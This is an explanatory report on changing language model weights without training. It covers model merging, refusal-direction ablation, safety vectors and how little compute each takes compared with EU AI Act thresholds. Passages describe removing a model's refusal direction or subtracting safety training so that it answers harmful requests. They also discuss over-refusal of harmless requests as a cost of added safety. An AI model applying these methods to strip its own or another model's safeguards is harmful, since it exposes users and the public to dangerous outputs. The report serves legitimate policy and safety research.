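# Changing an AI Model Without Training It: Merging, Refusal Ablation, Weight Editing and the Limits of Compute Thresholds

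## What does it mean to change a model without training it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes answers, essays and code by repeatedly computing which word is likely to come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training, which means running the program on trillions of words and adjusting the weights whenever it predicts badly. Building a leading system this way now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

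Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can change those numbers directly with arithmetic, without any training. People average the weights of two models to make a third, cancel the part of a model that makes it decline requests, overwrite a stored fact, or round every number so that the file fits on a smaller machine. The arithmetic may take seconds, and the new model can behave quite differently from the one its developer released. This matters for law because the European Union's AI Act uses the amount of arithmetic used in training to decide which models need the closest oversight.

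### Inside the model

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) describes a family of models whose 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. ("Parameter" is another word for a weight.) Each layer multiplies the vector by matrices, which are large tables of weights, and the numbers this produces are called activations. The activations differ for every input, while the weights stay the same.

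Each layer computes something from the vector that enters it and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and their colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named this running total the residual stream, and their 2021 paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

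Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can describe the stream's contents in terms of directions. A direction is a fixed mix of the 4,096 numbers, much as north-east is a fixed mix of north and east. If a model adds a certain mix whenever it is about to decline a request, a researcher can measure how much of that mix is present, add more of it, or remove it. Elhage and her co-workers studied toy models of at most two layers, so their findings about particular circuits may not hold in large ones. The additive structure does hold, because it is part of the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Researchers still have to find out by experiment what a given direction does in a given model.

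### What training does, and where refusal comes from

A forward pass is a model's processing of text from input to output. In training, a backward pass follows. The program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then works back through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error. The list of these changes is called the gradient, and moving the weights slightly along it is called a gradient step. Training consists of many such steps.

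Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, Meta had Llama 3 predict the next token across about 15 trillion tokens of text, which gave the model most of its knowledge. The resulting model could continue a text but did not behave like an assistant. In post-training, Meta taught it to follow instructions over several rounds, using example answers first and then pairs of answers in which one was preferable. Meta also added its safety measures in this stage. A model learns to refuse requests its developer considers harmful through the same kind of weight adjustment that taught it grammar, and this behavior is stored in the same weights. Meta also published a separate model, Llama Guard 3, that screens inputs and outputs, but someone who runs Llama 3 on their own machine can leave it out.

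Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works beside the originals, needs fewer computing resources. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. Training changes only B and A. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that LoRA in its smallest form trains about 3 million numbers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. A user can load the adapter alongside the model or permanently add the product BA to the weights.

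These methods all require access to the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through a chat window or programming interface, which it can monitor, restrict or withdraw. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, alter and pass on, and the developer cannot recall it, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains. Altered versions circulate mainly through model hubs, which are websites where users upload and download weights. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face, the best-known hub, already hosts thousands of versions with their safeguards deliberately removed.

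### Four changes to the weights, and one that leaves them alone

Merging combines two or more models into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. The simplest method averages the weights that occupy the same position in each model. Song and Zheng (2026) stress in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that the models being merged should descend from the same pre-trained model.

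Refusal ablation begins by finding a model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on requests it declines and on requests it answers. Removing this direction from the activations, or changing the weights so that no layer can produce it, makes the model refuse far less.

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weight matrices to alter its output about a chosen fact, for instance so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The aim is to leave its output about other facts unchanged.

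Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a model of 8 billion weights from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, but adds a small rounding error to nearly every weight.

Activation steering adds or removes a direction in a model's activations while the model runs. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, so the model returns to its original behavior when steering is turned off.

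Most of these methods use no gradient steps. Averaging, plain rounding, ablation and steering along a direction found by subtraction need at most forward passes. The best-known knowledge-editing methods do use gradients, but only in a short search for the activation that would produce the new fact. The model's weights stay frozen during this search, and a formula then gives the change to the weights. Some variants of the other methods take more compute, such as searching through many possible merges for the best one or including a round of retraining in quantization. Fine-tuning and adapters do require training, though much less than the original model did.

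### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate needs only the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of six comes from counting the operations each weight requires per token. In the forward pass, the program multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, so a forward pass over D tokens takes about 2 × P × D operations. The backward pass uses one multiplication and one addition per weight to carry the error back to the layer's input, and another of each to work out how the weight should change. These four operations bring the total to six per weight per token, or about 6 × P × D for the whole training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language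 Models* (2020), and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the same formula to companies that must work out whether the AI Act covers their models.

Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) gives about 3.8 × 10^25, which matches the compute that Meta reports.

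The formula omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which transformers do in every layer and which grows with the length of the text. Using the fuller expression from Kaplan and his co-workers, this work comes to about 13% of a forward pass for the 8-billion-parameter model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, and the share would be much larger for very long texts. Some models also use only part of their weights for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore counts only active parameters. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, it also adds the forward passes that produce those answers. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Errors of this size make no difference to the comparison below, where the gaps reach factors of millions.

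### What each change costs

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the smaller Llama 3, takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission uses a third of the original compute, here 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, as its indicative test of when someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of a provider. The times in the last column assume a single A100, an older data-centre chip, running at 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the effective speed in one of the Commission's worked examples.

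| Operation | Arithmetic | FLOP | Against one third of the original compute | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3 times as much | about 150 years |
| One third of the original training | (7.2 × 10^23) ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10^23 | equal | about 50 years |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^6 | at most about 5 × 10^16 | 1 part in 5 million | about 5 minutes |
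| Finding a direction from 25,600 tokens | 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 25,600 | about 4 × 10^14 | 1 part in 590 million | about 3 seconds |
| Averaging with another model | 2 × (8 × 10^9) | about 2 × 10^10 | 1 part in 15 trillion | about a ten-thousandth of a second |

The fine-tuning figure is an upper bound because training an adapter takes less compute. With LoRA, the program skips most of the third piece of work, finding how each original weight should change. Thinking Machines put the total at slightly more than two thirds of full fine-tuning, or a little over 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP for the million tokens in the table.

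The 25,600 tokens are an assumption, equal to 256 prompts of 100 tokens each. Ten times as many would still take under half a minute. Writing the change into the weights afterwards adds a few operations per weight, far fewer than the forward passes need. For averaging, the program adds two numbers and halves the sum, once per weight. In practice, reading two large files from disk takes far longer than the arithmetic. The figure also excludes training the second model, which somebody else has usually already paid for.

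To reach 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP by fine-tuning this model, a modifier would have to train it on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as in its original training. Hardly anyone who adapts a published model trains it on that scale.

### Why this is a puzzle for the law

Legislators had reasons to count compute. Kaplan and his co-workers found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Their fitted curve implies that ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, provided that model size and data also grow. Compute is also practical for regulators because, as the European Commission points out, it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that a provider can estimate fairly easily. The Commission uses compute but calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A model that generates text and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train generally counts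 as a general-purpose model. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and secure it. The 8-billion-parameter model falls between the two thresholds, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model is above both.

This reasoning fits a model that someone builds from scratch, but it fits much less well when someone else alters an existing model. Removing a refusal direction adds no knowledge of chemistry or programming, yet it changes which requests the model will answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested this with 100 harmful instructions. The unaltered chat models refused nearly all of them. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found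 distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, but even 11 searches of the size in the table would take only about 5 × 10^15 FLOP in total.

Changes that take little compute can probably affect a model's abilities as well as the way it responds. Song and Zheng report that some merged models have outperformed the fine-tuned models they were made from.

An altered copy of the 8-billion-parameter model still took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train originally, and a regulator who looks at total compute will find that figure. Problems arise when a law instead considers how much compute was added by the person who altered the model. Rounding the weights to save memory and making a model comply with harmful requests, when it used to refuse nearly all of them, both add almost no compute.

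## How can averaging the weights of two models produce a working model?

A weight matters only in combination with the weights around it, so there is no obvious reason why averaging it with the weight in the same position in another model should give anything useful. The average of two networks trained separately from scratch is usually worthless, so the models in a merge should share a pre-trained ancestor, as they do in all the merges described below.

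### Averaging many versions of one model

Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different settings, such as the size of the gradient step, and keep only the version that scores best. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the versions' weights instead. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images and text, 72 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The best single version labelled 80.38% of the test photographs correctly, but the average of all 72 labelled only 79.97% correctly, since a few bad versions can pull the average down.

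The researchers did better with a "greedy soup", which scored 81.03%. They ranked the versions by accuracy on a separate set of photographs, then added them to the average one at a time, best first, keeping each only if the average's accuracy on that set did not drop. The gain was larger on five image collections that differ from the training photographs, such as sketches. The soup averaged 50.75% on these, against 47.83% for the best single version. On a bigger model, ViT-G, a greedy soup raised accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94%, then a record.

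Running all the models and combining their outputs gives similar accuracy but takes more compute, whereas a soup takes no more compute to run than one model. But the parents of these soups had all learned the same task, so the results do not show whether averaging can combine different skills.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two working networks can produce one that fails. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute x − y. Its first unit copies x, its second copies y, and the output layer multiplies them by +1 and −1 and adds the results. Another network can compute the same thing with its units in the opposite order, so that the first copies y, the second copies x, and the output weights are −1 and +1. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both output weights zero, so the new network outputs zero whatever x and y are.

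Large networks have the same problem many times over. Song and Zheng note that a network with L hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^L equivalent orderings. A single layer of ten units has about 3.6 million. Training from a random start reaches one of these orderings by chance, so two separate runs are unlikely to reach the same one. Fine-tuning largely preserves the pre-trained model's ordering, so the unit in a given position does roughly the same job in each fine-tuned copy. Researchers have written algorithms that match up the units of unrelated networks before averaging, though mismatches in the activations can remain.

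The technical name for the property that merging needs is linear mode connectivity. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two lists of weights and consider every blend of them:

θ(α) = (1 − α) × θ₁ + α × θ₂, with α between 0 and 1

The loss barrier is the highest loss, or prediction error, of any blend on the line between the two parents, minus the loss of the worse parent. If the barrier is close to zero, the parents are linearly mode connected and their average should work about as well as they do. Wortsman and colleagues mapped the error of CLIP on a plane through the starting model and two fine-tuned versions. They found a single basin, with the lowest error between the three models.

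Song and Zheng also show that if both parents are near a minimum and the loss is smooth, the loss of their midpoint exceeds the parents' average loss by at most (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². K measures how sharply the loss can curve, and the last term is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Doubling the distance quadruples this limit, but fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, which keeps the distance small.

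Merging can fail even when two models share an ancestor. In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly degrades performance, although both descend from Llama 2. They attribute such failures to differences in the models' architecture and in how they split text into tokens. Very large gradient steps during fine-tuning can also move a model out of the basin it started in.

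### Adding and subtracting what fine-tuning changed

Averaging treats a model as one block. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, separated out the part that fine-tuning had contributed. They defined a task vector τ (tau) as the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and built new models by adding such vectors back to the base:

new weights = base weights + λ₁ × τ₁ + λ₂ × τ₂ + …

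The factor λ (lambda) sets how strongly each change applies. With one task vector and λ = 1, the formula gives the fine-tuned model. With two vectors and λ = 0.5 for each, it gives the plain average of the two fine-tuned models.

The researchers tried this with CLIP on eight image tasks, including recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite pictures. A model with two added task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned for those tasks, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting task vectors also works. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its ability to predict ordinary text barely declined.

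Part of the explanation is geometric. Ilharco and his co-workers found that the task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, so adding one does little to cancel another. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that when two task vectors are added to a model, its activations are approximately the sum of the activations of two models with one vector each. The paper acknowledges that it is still unclear why summing activations should give a model that can do both tasks.

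### What happens when two changes conflict

Two vectors can be nearly perpendicular overall and still change many individual weights in opposite directions. The table shows what happens to three invented weights when a maths model and a coding model are merged.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Maths model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Coding model | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
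| Maths task vector | +0.30 | +0.40 | −0.02 |
| Coding task vector | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Merge with λ = 0.5 (plain average) | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.24 |
| Merge with λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Merge with TIES | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The problem is weight 2, which maths training raised by 0.40 and coding training lowered by 0.20. The plain average raises it by 0.10, which is only a quarter of the maths model's increase and in the opposite direction to the coding model's change.

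TIES, a method from 2023, handles such conflicts in three steps. First, it trims each task vector to its largest changes. If it keeps two out of three here, the maths vector loses its −0.02 and the coding vector its +0.10. Second, it adds up the remaining changes for each weight and takes the sign of the total. For weight 2 the total is 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20, so the sign is positive. Third, it averages only the changes that have this sign. For weight 2, it therefore discards the coding model's −0.20 and applies the maths model's +0.40 in full. The other two weights each have one change left after trimming, which TIES also applies in full.

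DARE, which He and his co-workers also tested, sets a random share p of the changes in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, nine changes in ten become zero and the rest become ten times as large, so the expected size of each change stays the same. Two task vectors treated this way overlap on only about one weight in a hundred. The method depends on many of the fine-tuning changes being redundant, so that a random tenth of them, scaled up, can replace the full set.

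Neither method measures which change matters more for behaviour. TIES favours the larger change, which may not be the more important one. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two versions of a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. They had trained one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts and the other, on about 29 times as many examples, to refuse harmful requests. The two task vectors were almost exactly perpendicular, but the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, and TIES resolved 73.5% of the sign conflicts in its favour. The grading model had graded 77% of prompts correctly before merging, but none of the four merging methods tested produced a model that graded more than 12.9% correctly.

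The researchers then retrained the refusal model on the same number of examples as the grading model. Three of the four methods still scored 10.5% or less, so the difference in data was not the only cause. The test covered only one pair of small models, but it shows that merging can lose a skill even when the task vectors are perpendicular.

### How much ability does merging add?

How well a merged model performs depends on what it is compared with, and it usually does worse than the specialist models it combines. He et al. fine-tuned each of eight Llama and Gemma base models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, into five specialists, one each for mathematics, coding, languages, following instructions, and safety. They then merged each set of five with eight methods, one of them in two variants. Averaged over all base models, the merges kept between 83.0% and 89.7% of the specialists' performance.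 Task arithmetic kept 87.2%, TIES 84.8%, and DARE and plain averaging 83.1% each. TIES and DARE, which were built to resolve conflicts between the merged models, did not beat the simpler task arithmetic.

The researchers also trained models jointly on the data for all five skills. These models were generally better at the skills than the merged models, especially when the tasks did not conflict and the researchers could balance the data. The merged models kept more of the base model's other knowledge, probably because they stayed closer to its weights. But joint training needs all the data in one place, and someone who downloads two finished models rarely has that data.

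Fine-tuned models found online are less controlled than the specialist models researchers train for experiments. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, merged random selections, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their own base model on average. Merging two of them by task arithmetic beat the base about half the time, with no average gain. Merging all 12 by task arithmetic beat the base for all four models, by about one percentage point on average. TIES gained 0.13 points, and two newer methods made the models worse.

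For three of the four base models, merges of four or more versions usually also beat the best single fine-tuned version. But for both Qwen models, even the best fine-tuned version scored below the base model, so part of the merges' lead over it was a return to the base model's level. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong fine-tuned version, the average merge never matched that version.

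*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging with joint training for models that carry out tasks on a computer, using a set of simulated apps called AppWorld. McClendon trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on easy tasks, another on medium tasks, and a third on both. On 168 new tasks, the jointly trained model completed 16.1%. A merge of the easy and medium specialists completed 14.3% with the TIES method and 15.5% with another method, RAM+. The joint model's margin of error ran from 10.7% to 21.4%, and McClendon trained each model only once, so differences this small could easily be chance. For the same reason, the similar scores are only weak evidence that merging works as well as joint training.

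The models differed on a finer measure, the average share of each AppWorld task's tests that they passed. The jointly trained model passed 54%, while the merges passed 45% and 46%. The specialist for medium tasks also beat both merges, with 52%. On individual tasks, the merges' scores were closer to the average of their two parents' scores than to the better parent's score. McClendon warns against reading this as a loss of capability, since the merges completed slightly more whole tasks than the medium-task specialist.

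Someone who merges models also has to choose the settings, which takes additional compute. He and his colleagues tried ten values of λ for task arithmetic and 30 combinations of settings for TIES and for DARE, and found that testing the candidates could take longer than the merging. Takuya Akiba and co-workers developed evolutionary merging, which automates this search. In outline, a program generates many merging recipes, scores the resulting models on a set of questions, keeps the best recipes, varies them and repeats. It uses compute for evaluation and needs no gradients.

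Suppose such a search tests 1,000 candidate models, each with 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 tokens each. That takes 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is roughly 100 million times the arithmetic of a single merge but 1/150,000 of a third of the compute that trained the original model. The highest-scoring candidate may have done well partly by luck, so a fair test of it needs questions the search didn't use.

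### The Chimera: a merge with 671 billion parameters

Most of these experiments used models that fit on one or two graphics chips. In *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues at the German company TNG Technology Consulting merged some of the largest open-weight models of the time. The parent models came from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One parent, R1, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, while the other, V3-0324, answers directly and more briefly. Both descend from DeepSeek-V3, so they meet the condition of a common ancestor.

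These models have a mixture-of-experts design. Most of their layers contain 256 blocks of weights called routed experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. A shared expert and the attention weights, which relate tokens to one another, process every token. As a result, only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are active for each token. The design also gave TNG natural boundaries for dividing up the weights.

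For each of the 91,991 weight tables in the model files, TNG's program could keep V3-0324's version, take R1's, or blend the two in a chosen ratio. The team tried blending the whole model and blending only the routed experts, and reports that none of the resulting models was broken. The version it released, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, involved no averaging. TNG took all the routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the router, the shared experts and the attention weights, from V3-0324, and did no training afterwards.

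The team measured ability as the average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. By this measure the Chimera came close to R1 while producing about 40% fewer output tokens, which makes each answer faster and cheaper. It was also competitive on a programming benchmark. The developers ran these tests themselves and acknowledge that their benchmarks were not comprehensive. TNG reports that by late May 2025 the model was processing nearly 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting platform.

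Other methods may shorten answers better than merging does. Klagges and his co-workers cite the developers of the Kimi models, who found that fine-tuning with a penalty for length produced more token-efficient models than merging did. They also cite a study in which researchers merging models with 14 and 32 billion parameters struggled to shorten answers without losing reasoning quality. The successes they list from before the Chimera were mostly with small models, including Akiba's evolutionary merges, which improved performance in Japanese.

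As R1's share of the blended weights rose, the reasoning score improved gradually, but the marker that R1 writes between its reasoning and its final answer appeared almost all at once. Blends in which R1's share was below about half generally did not produce the marker, while those with a share of 0.504 or more usually did. A small change in the mixing ratio can therefore switch a behaviour on or off, and nobody could have predicted the exact point by looking at the two parent models.

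### Can a merge do anything its parents could not?

A merge is computed only from its parents' weights, but it can still score higher than every parent because a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its weights. The greedy soups did, and so did many of the merges of public models, by about a point. In *MergeBench*, one method brought the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma to 106.5% of its specialists' performance. That figure is an average of five ratios, so one weak specialist could push it above 100%.

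An experiment by Ilharco and his co-workers comes closer to producing a new ability. They wanted a model to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, without using any labelled Amazon reviews. They took the task vector of a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews, added one from a model trained to predict the text of Amazon reviews, and subtracted the equivalent vector for Yelp text. With T5-base, the merged model reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on Yelp labels alone and 93.2% for one trained on labelled Amazon reviews. The merge combined one parent's ability to judge reviews with another's ability to model Amazon's text, though no parent had learned this exact task.

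McClendon's AppWorld results suggest the opposite. On 63 hard tasks, each parent solved one and neither merge solved any. Picking the better specialist for each task would also have scored higher than the jointly trained model, so even joint training did not produce skills beyond those of the specialists on this benchmark. However, these tests had little power to detect a rare new ability, and the benchmarks in most merging studies measure each skill separately. A merge could matter more for a job that needs two skills at once, such as writing chemistry software, where one parent is good at chemistry and the other at programming.

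## Can merging remove or restore safety training?

Merging models combines their weights, including the effects of any safety training, so the merged model may answer harmful requests that one of the original models would have declined. Researchers have also used the same arithmetic to restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning.

### The safety vector

A safety vector is a task vector for safety training. It consists of the weights of a safety-trained ("aligned") model minus the weights of the same model without that training:

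δ = aligned weights − unaligned weights

Adding δ to a related model should make it decline more harmful requests, and subtracting δ should make it decline fewer. Subtracting δ from the aligned model is certain to work, because by definition it gives back the unaligned model. Song and Zheng list this among the risks of merging, but anyone who computed δ from those two models already has the unaligned one. Subtraction produces a new model only when someone applies it to a third one, such as another developer's fine-tuned version.

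That step works only if the vector contains little besides safety training and has the same effect in the third model as in the pair it came from. The difference between a pre-trained model and its chat version fails the first condition, because the same post-training also taught the chat model to follow instructions. Subtracting the difference removes that ability too. The amount subtracted also matters. Song and Zheng report that subtracting a task vector aggressively to remove bias often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while a cautious subtraction may remove too little of the bias.

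Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, found a way to separate safety from helpfulness. They took the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned a copy on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers. Earlier work had found that such a copy loses its safety but stays helpful, so the difference between the two models should consist mostly of safety. Their method, RESTA, then treats the damage from ordinary fine-tuning as a loss along this one vector:

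damaged weights = ideal fine-tuned weights − λ × δ

Here λ is the amount of safety lost. Adding γ × δ changes the error to −(λ − γ) × δ. If γ equals λ, the repair is exact. If γ is smaller, some of the damage remains, and if it is larger, the model ends up with more of the safety vector than it started with, which could make it refuse harmless requests. Nobody can observe λ directly, and the formula assumes that fine-tuning damaged safety only in the direction of δ.

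### Losing safety by accident

A model can lose some of its safety training before anyone merges it. Bhardwaj and his co-workers fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on five ordinary datasets, covering general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming, and mathematics. They then asked 550 harmful questions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The original model gave unsafe answers to 2.2% of the questions, compared with an average of 33.6% after fine-tuning with LoRA and 22.2% after full fine-tuning. A mathematics model downloaded for a merge may therefore have already lost much of its safety training, even though its developer never intended this.

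An early study by Hammoud and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Later papers sometimes overstate this finding. For example, Roy, Patel and colleagues cite it in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (2025) as evidence that merges can become unsafe even when every parent is safe, but Hammoud's merges included an unsafe parent.

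Roy's team also ran its own comparison, in which it merged four versions of Llama 3 8B. The version with extra safety training produced toxic text in 6.1% of cases, the instruction-tuned version in 18.4%, and the two task specialists in about 25%. The merged model's rate was 22.7% with plain averaging, 21.9% with task arithmetic and 17.6% with TIES. The four parents' rates average less than 19%, so plain averaging produced a model closer to the specialists than an even mixture would be. Across four other model families, plain averaging gave 23.4% and TIES 18.5%. These figures measure toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests, and a model can give dangerous instructions politely.

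A merged model can still refuse most harmful requests when one of its parents is permissive. In the merges by Choudhary and colleagues described earlier, the model trained to grade medical prompts refused only 0.8% of adversarial harmful requests (those written to get around a model's safety training), while the model trained to refuse turned down 88.0%. The merges refused between 81.1% and 85.3%, probably because the refusal model had a much larger task vector. When the researchers retrained that model on far fewer examples, which shrank the largest changes to its weights, the merges refused only 29.2% to 69.2%. The retrained model itself refused only 77.0%, so the size of the vector can't explain the whole drop. Still, counting safe and unsafe parents is a poor way to predict how a merge will behave.

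People also merge chat models with their own pre-trained base models, which have had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the base model making up 10% to 90% of the merge. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the base model's level, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen.

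Such a merge could add risk even though the base model is already public. A base model is awkward to use as an assistant, but a blend might keep enough of the chat model's skill at following instructions to be useful, while losing enough of its safety training to comply with harmful requests. This possibility undermines the paper's argument that the merge adds no new risk because the base model is public and any blend must be at least as safe.

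### Adding safety back

Bhardwaj and his colleagues tested their repair on the same fine-tuned Llama 2 models. The table shows the share of harmful questions that received unsafe answers, averaged over the five datasets. CATQA is the team's own set of 550 questions. The last column shows the results when the vector is added after DARE has removed some of the fine-tuning changes.

| Test and type of fine-tuning | Original model | After fine-tuning | Safety vector added | Safety vector and DARE |
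|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA, LoRA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% |
| CATQA, full fine-tuning | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Three other tests, LoRA | 1.5% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 5.1% |
| Three other tests, full fine-tuning | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The repair was nearly complete after full fine-tuning and only partial after LoRA. The three other tests are better evidence than CATQA, because the researchers had used some CATQA questions to make the safety vector. They also translated CATQA into Vietnamese. On that version, the vector cut the LoRA models' rate of unsafe answers from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model. A vector made from English examples therefore also reduced unsafe answers in another language.

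Task performance fell only slightly, by an average of 2.41% for the LoRA models and 0.47% for the fully fine-tuned ones. But the researchers measured it with standard tests of reasoning, language, code and mathematics, which wouldn't show whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. They also used γ = 0.5 for every model, however damaged it was. On one safety test, the fully fine-tuned models gave fewer unsafe answers than the original model, 0.65% against 1.51%. That could be an improvement, or a sign that 0.5 was too high.

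Someone without a safety vector can still average a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without additional safety data. Averaging shrinks the changes that taught the new task along with the damage to safety, so it can work only where the model performs the task well with less than the full change. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* instead blends a specialist model's task vector with one from a general-purpose aligned model. It reports substantial gains in safety for Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance, with little or no loss of specialist skill.

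Newer methods are designed to protect safety during the merge itself. In each layer, SafeMerge, one of the methods in the comparison by Roy and colleagues, keeps the specialist's change if it points in a similar direction to the safety model's, and otherwise uses the safety model's change. SafeMerge reduced toxic output from the merged Llama 3 8B to 11.8%, about half the rate for plain averaging, but the merged model scored 1.6 points lower on usefulness than the first specialist.

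Roy's own method, AlignMerge, first estimates which directions in the weights most affect a model's behaviour on safety prompts. A program then searches for a merge that stays close to the specialists, with a penalty for moving far in those directions. A second penalty applies if the merge's alignment score falls below a chosen minimum. In the paper's example, the aligned model scores 0.90 and the minimum is 95% of that, or 0.855. A merge that scores 0.84 falls short by 0.015, and the second penalty is proportional to the square of that shortfall.

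AlignMerge lowered the toxicity rate to 8.3% while reducing usefulness by only 0.1 points. The rate rose to 14.7% without the first penalty and to 13.9% without the second, so both seem to help. Roy's team also reports the alignment score as a result. This score measures how cleanly a model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts separate, and AlignMerge should do well on it because the method was built to protect it. The toxicity rates are therefore more convincing, although the team ran the comparison with rival methods itself.

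### More refusals, and what they cost

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on most tests that use harmful requests. This problem came up early in work on merging. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods, applied directly, could not resolve the conflict between making a model safe and avoiding over-refusal (declining harmless requests).

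Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tried to reduce over-refusal by confining the safety vector to a small part of the model. They made intact chat models stricter, so their experiment doesn't show whether the method can repair a damaged one. For each of five categories of harm, they first compared how the model processed a harmful request followed by the start of a refusal with how it processed the same request followed by the start of a compliant answer. They then ranked components in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately, by their contribution to the difference.

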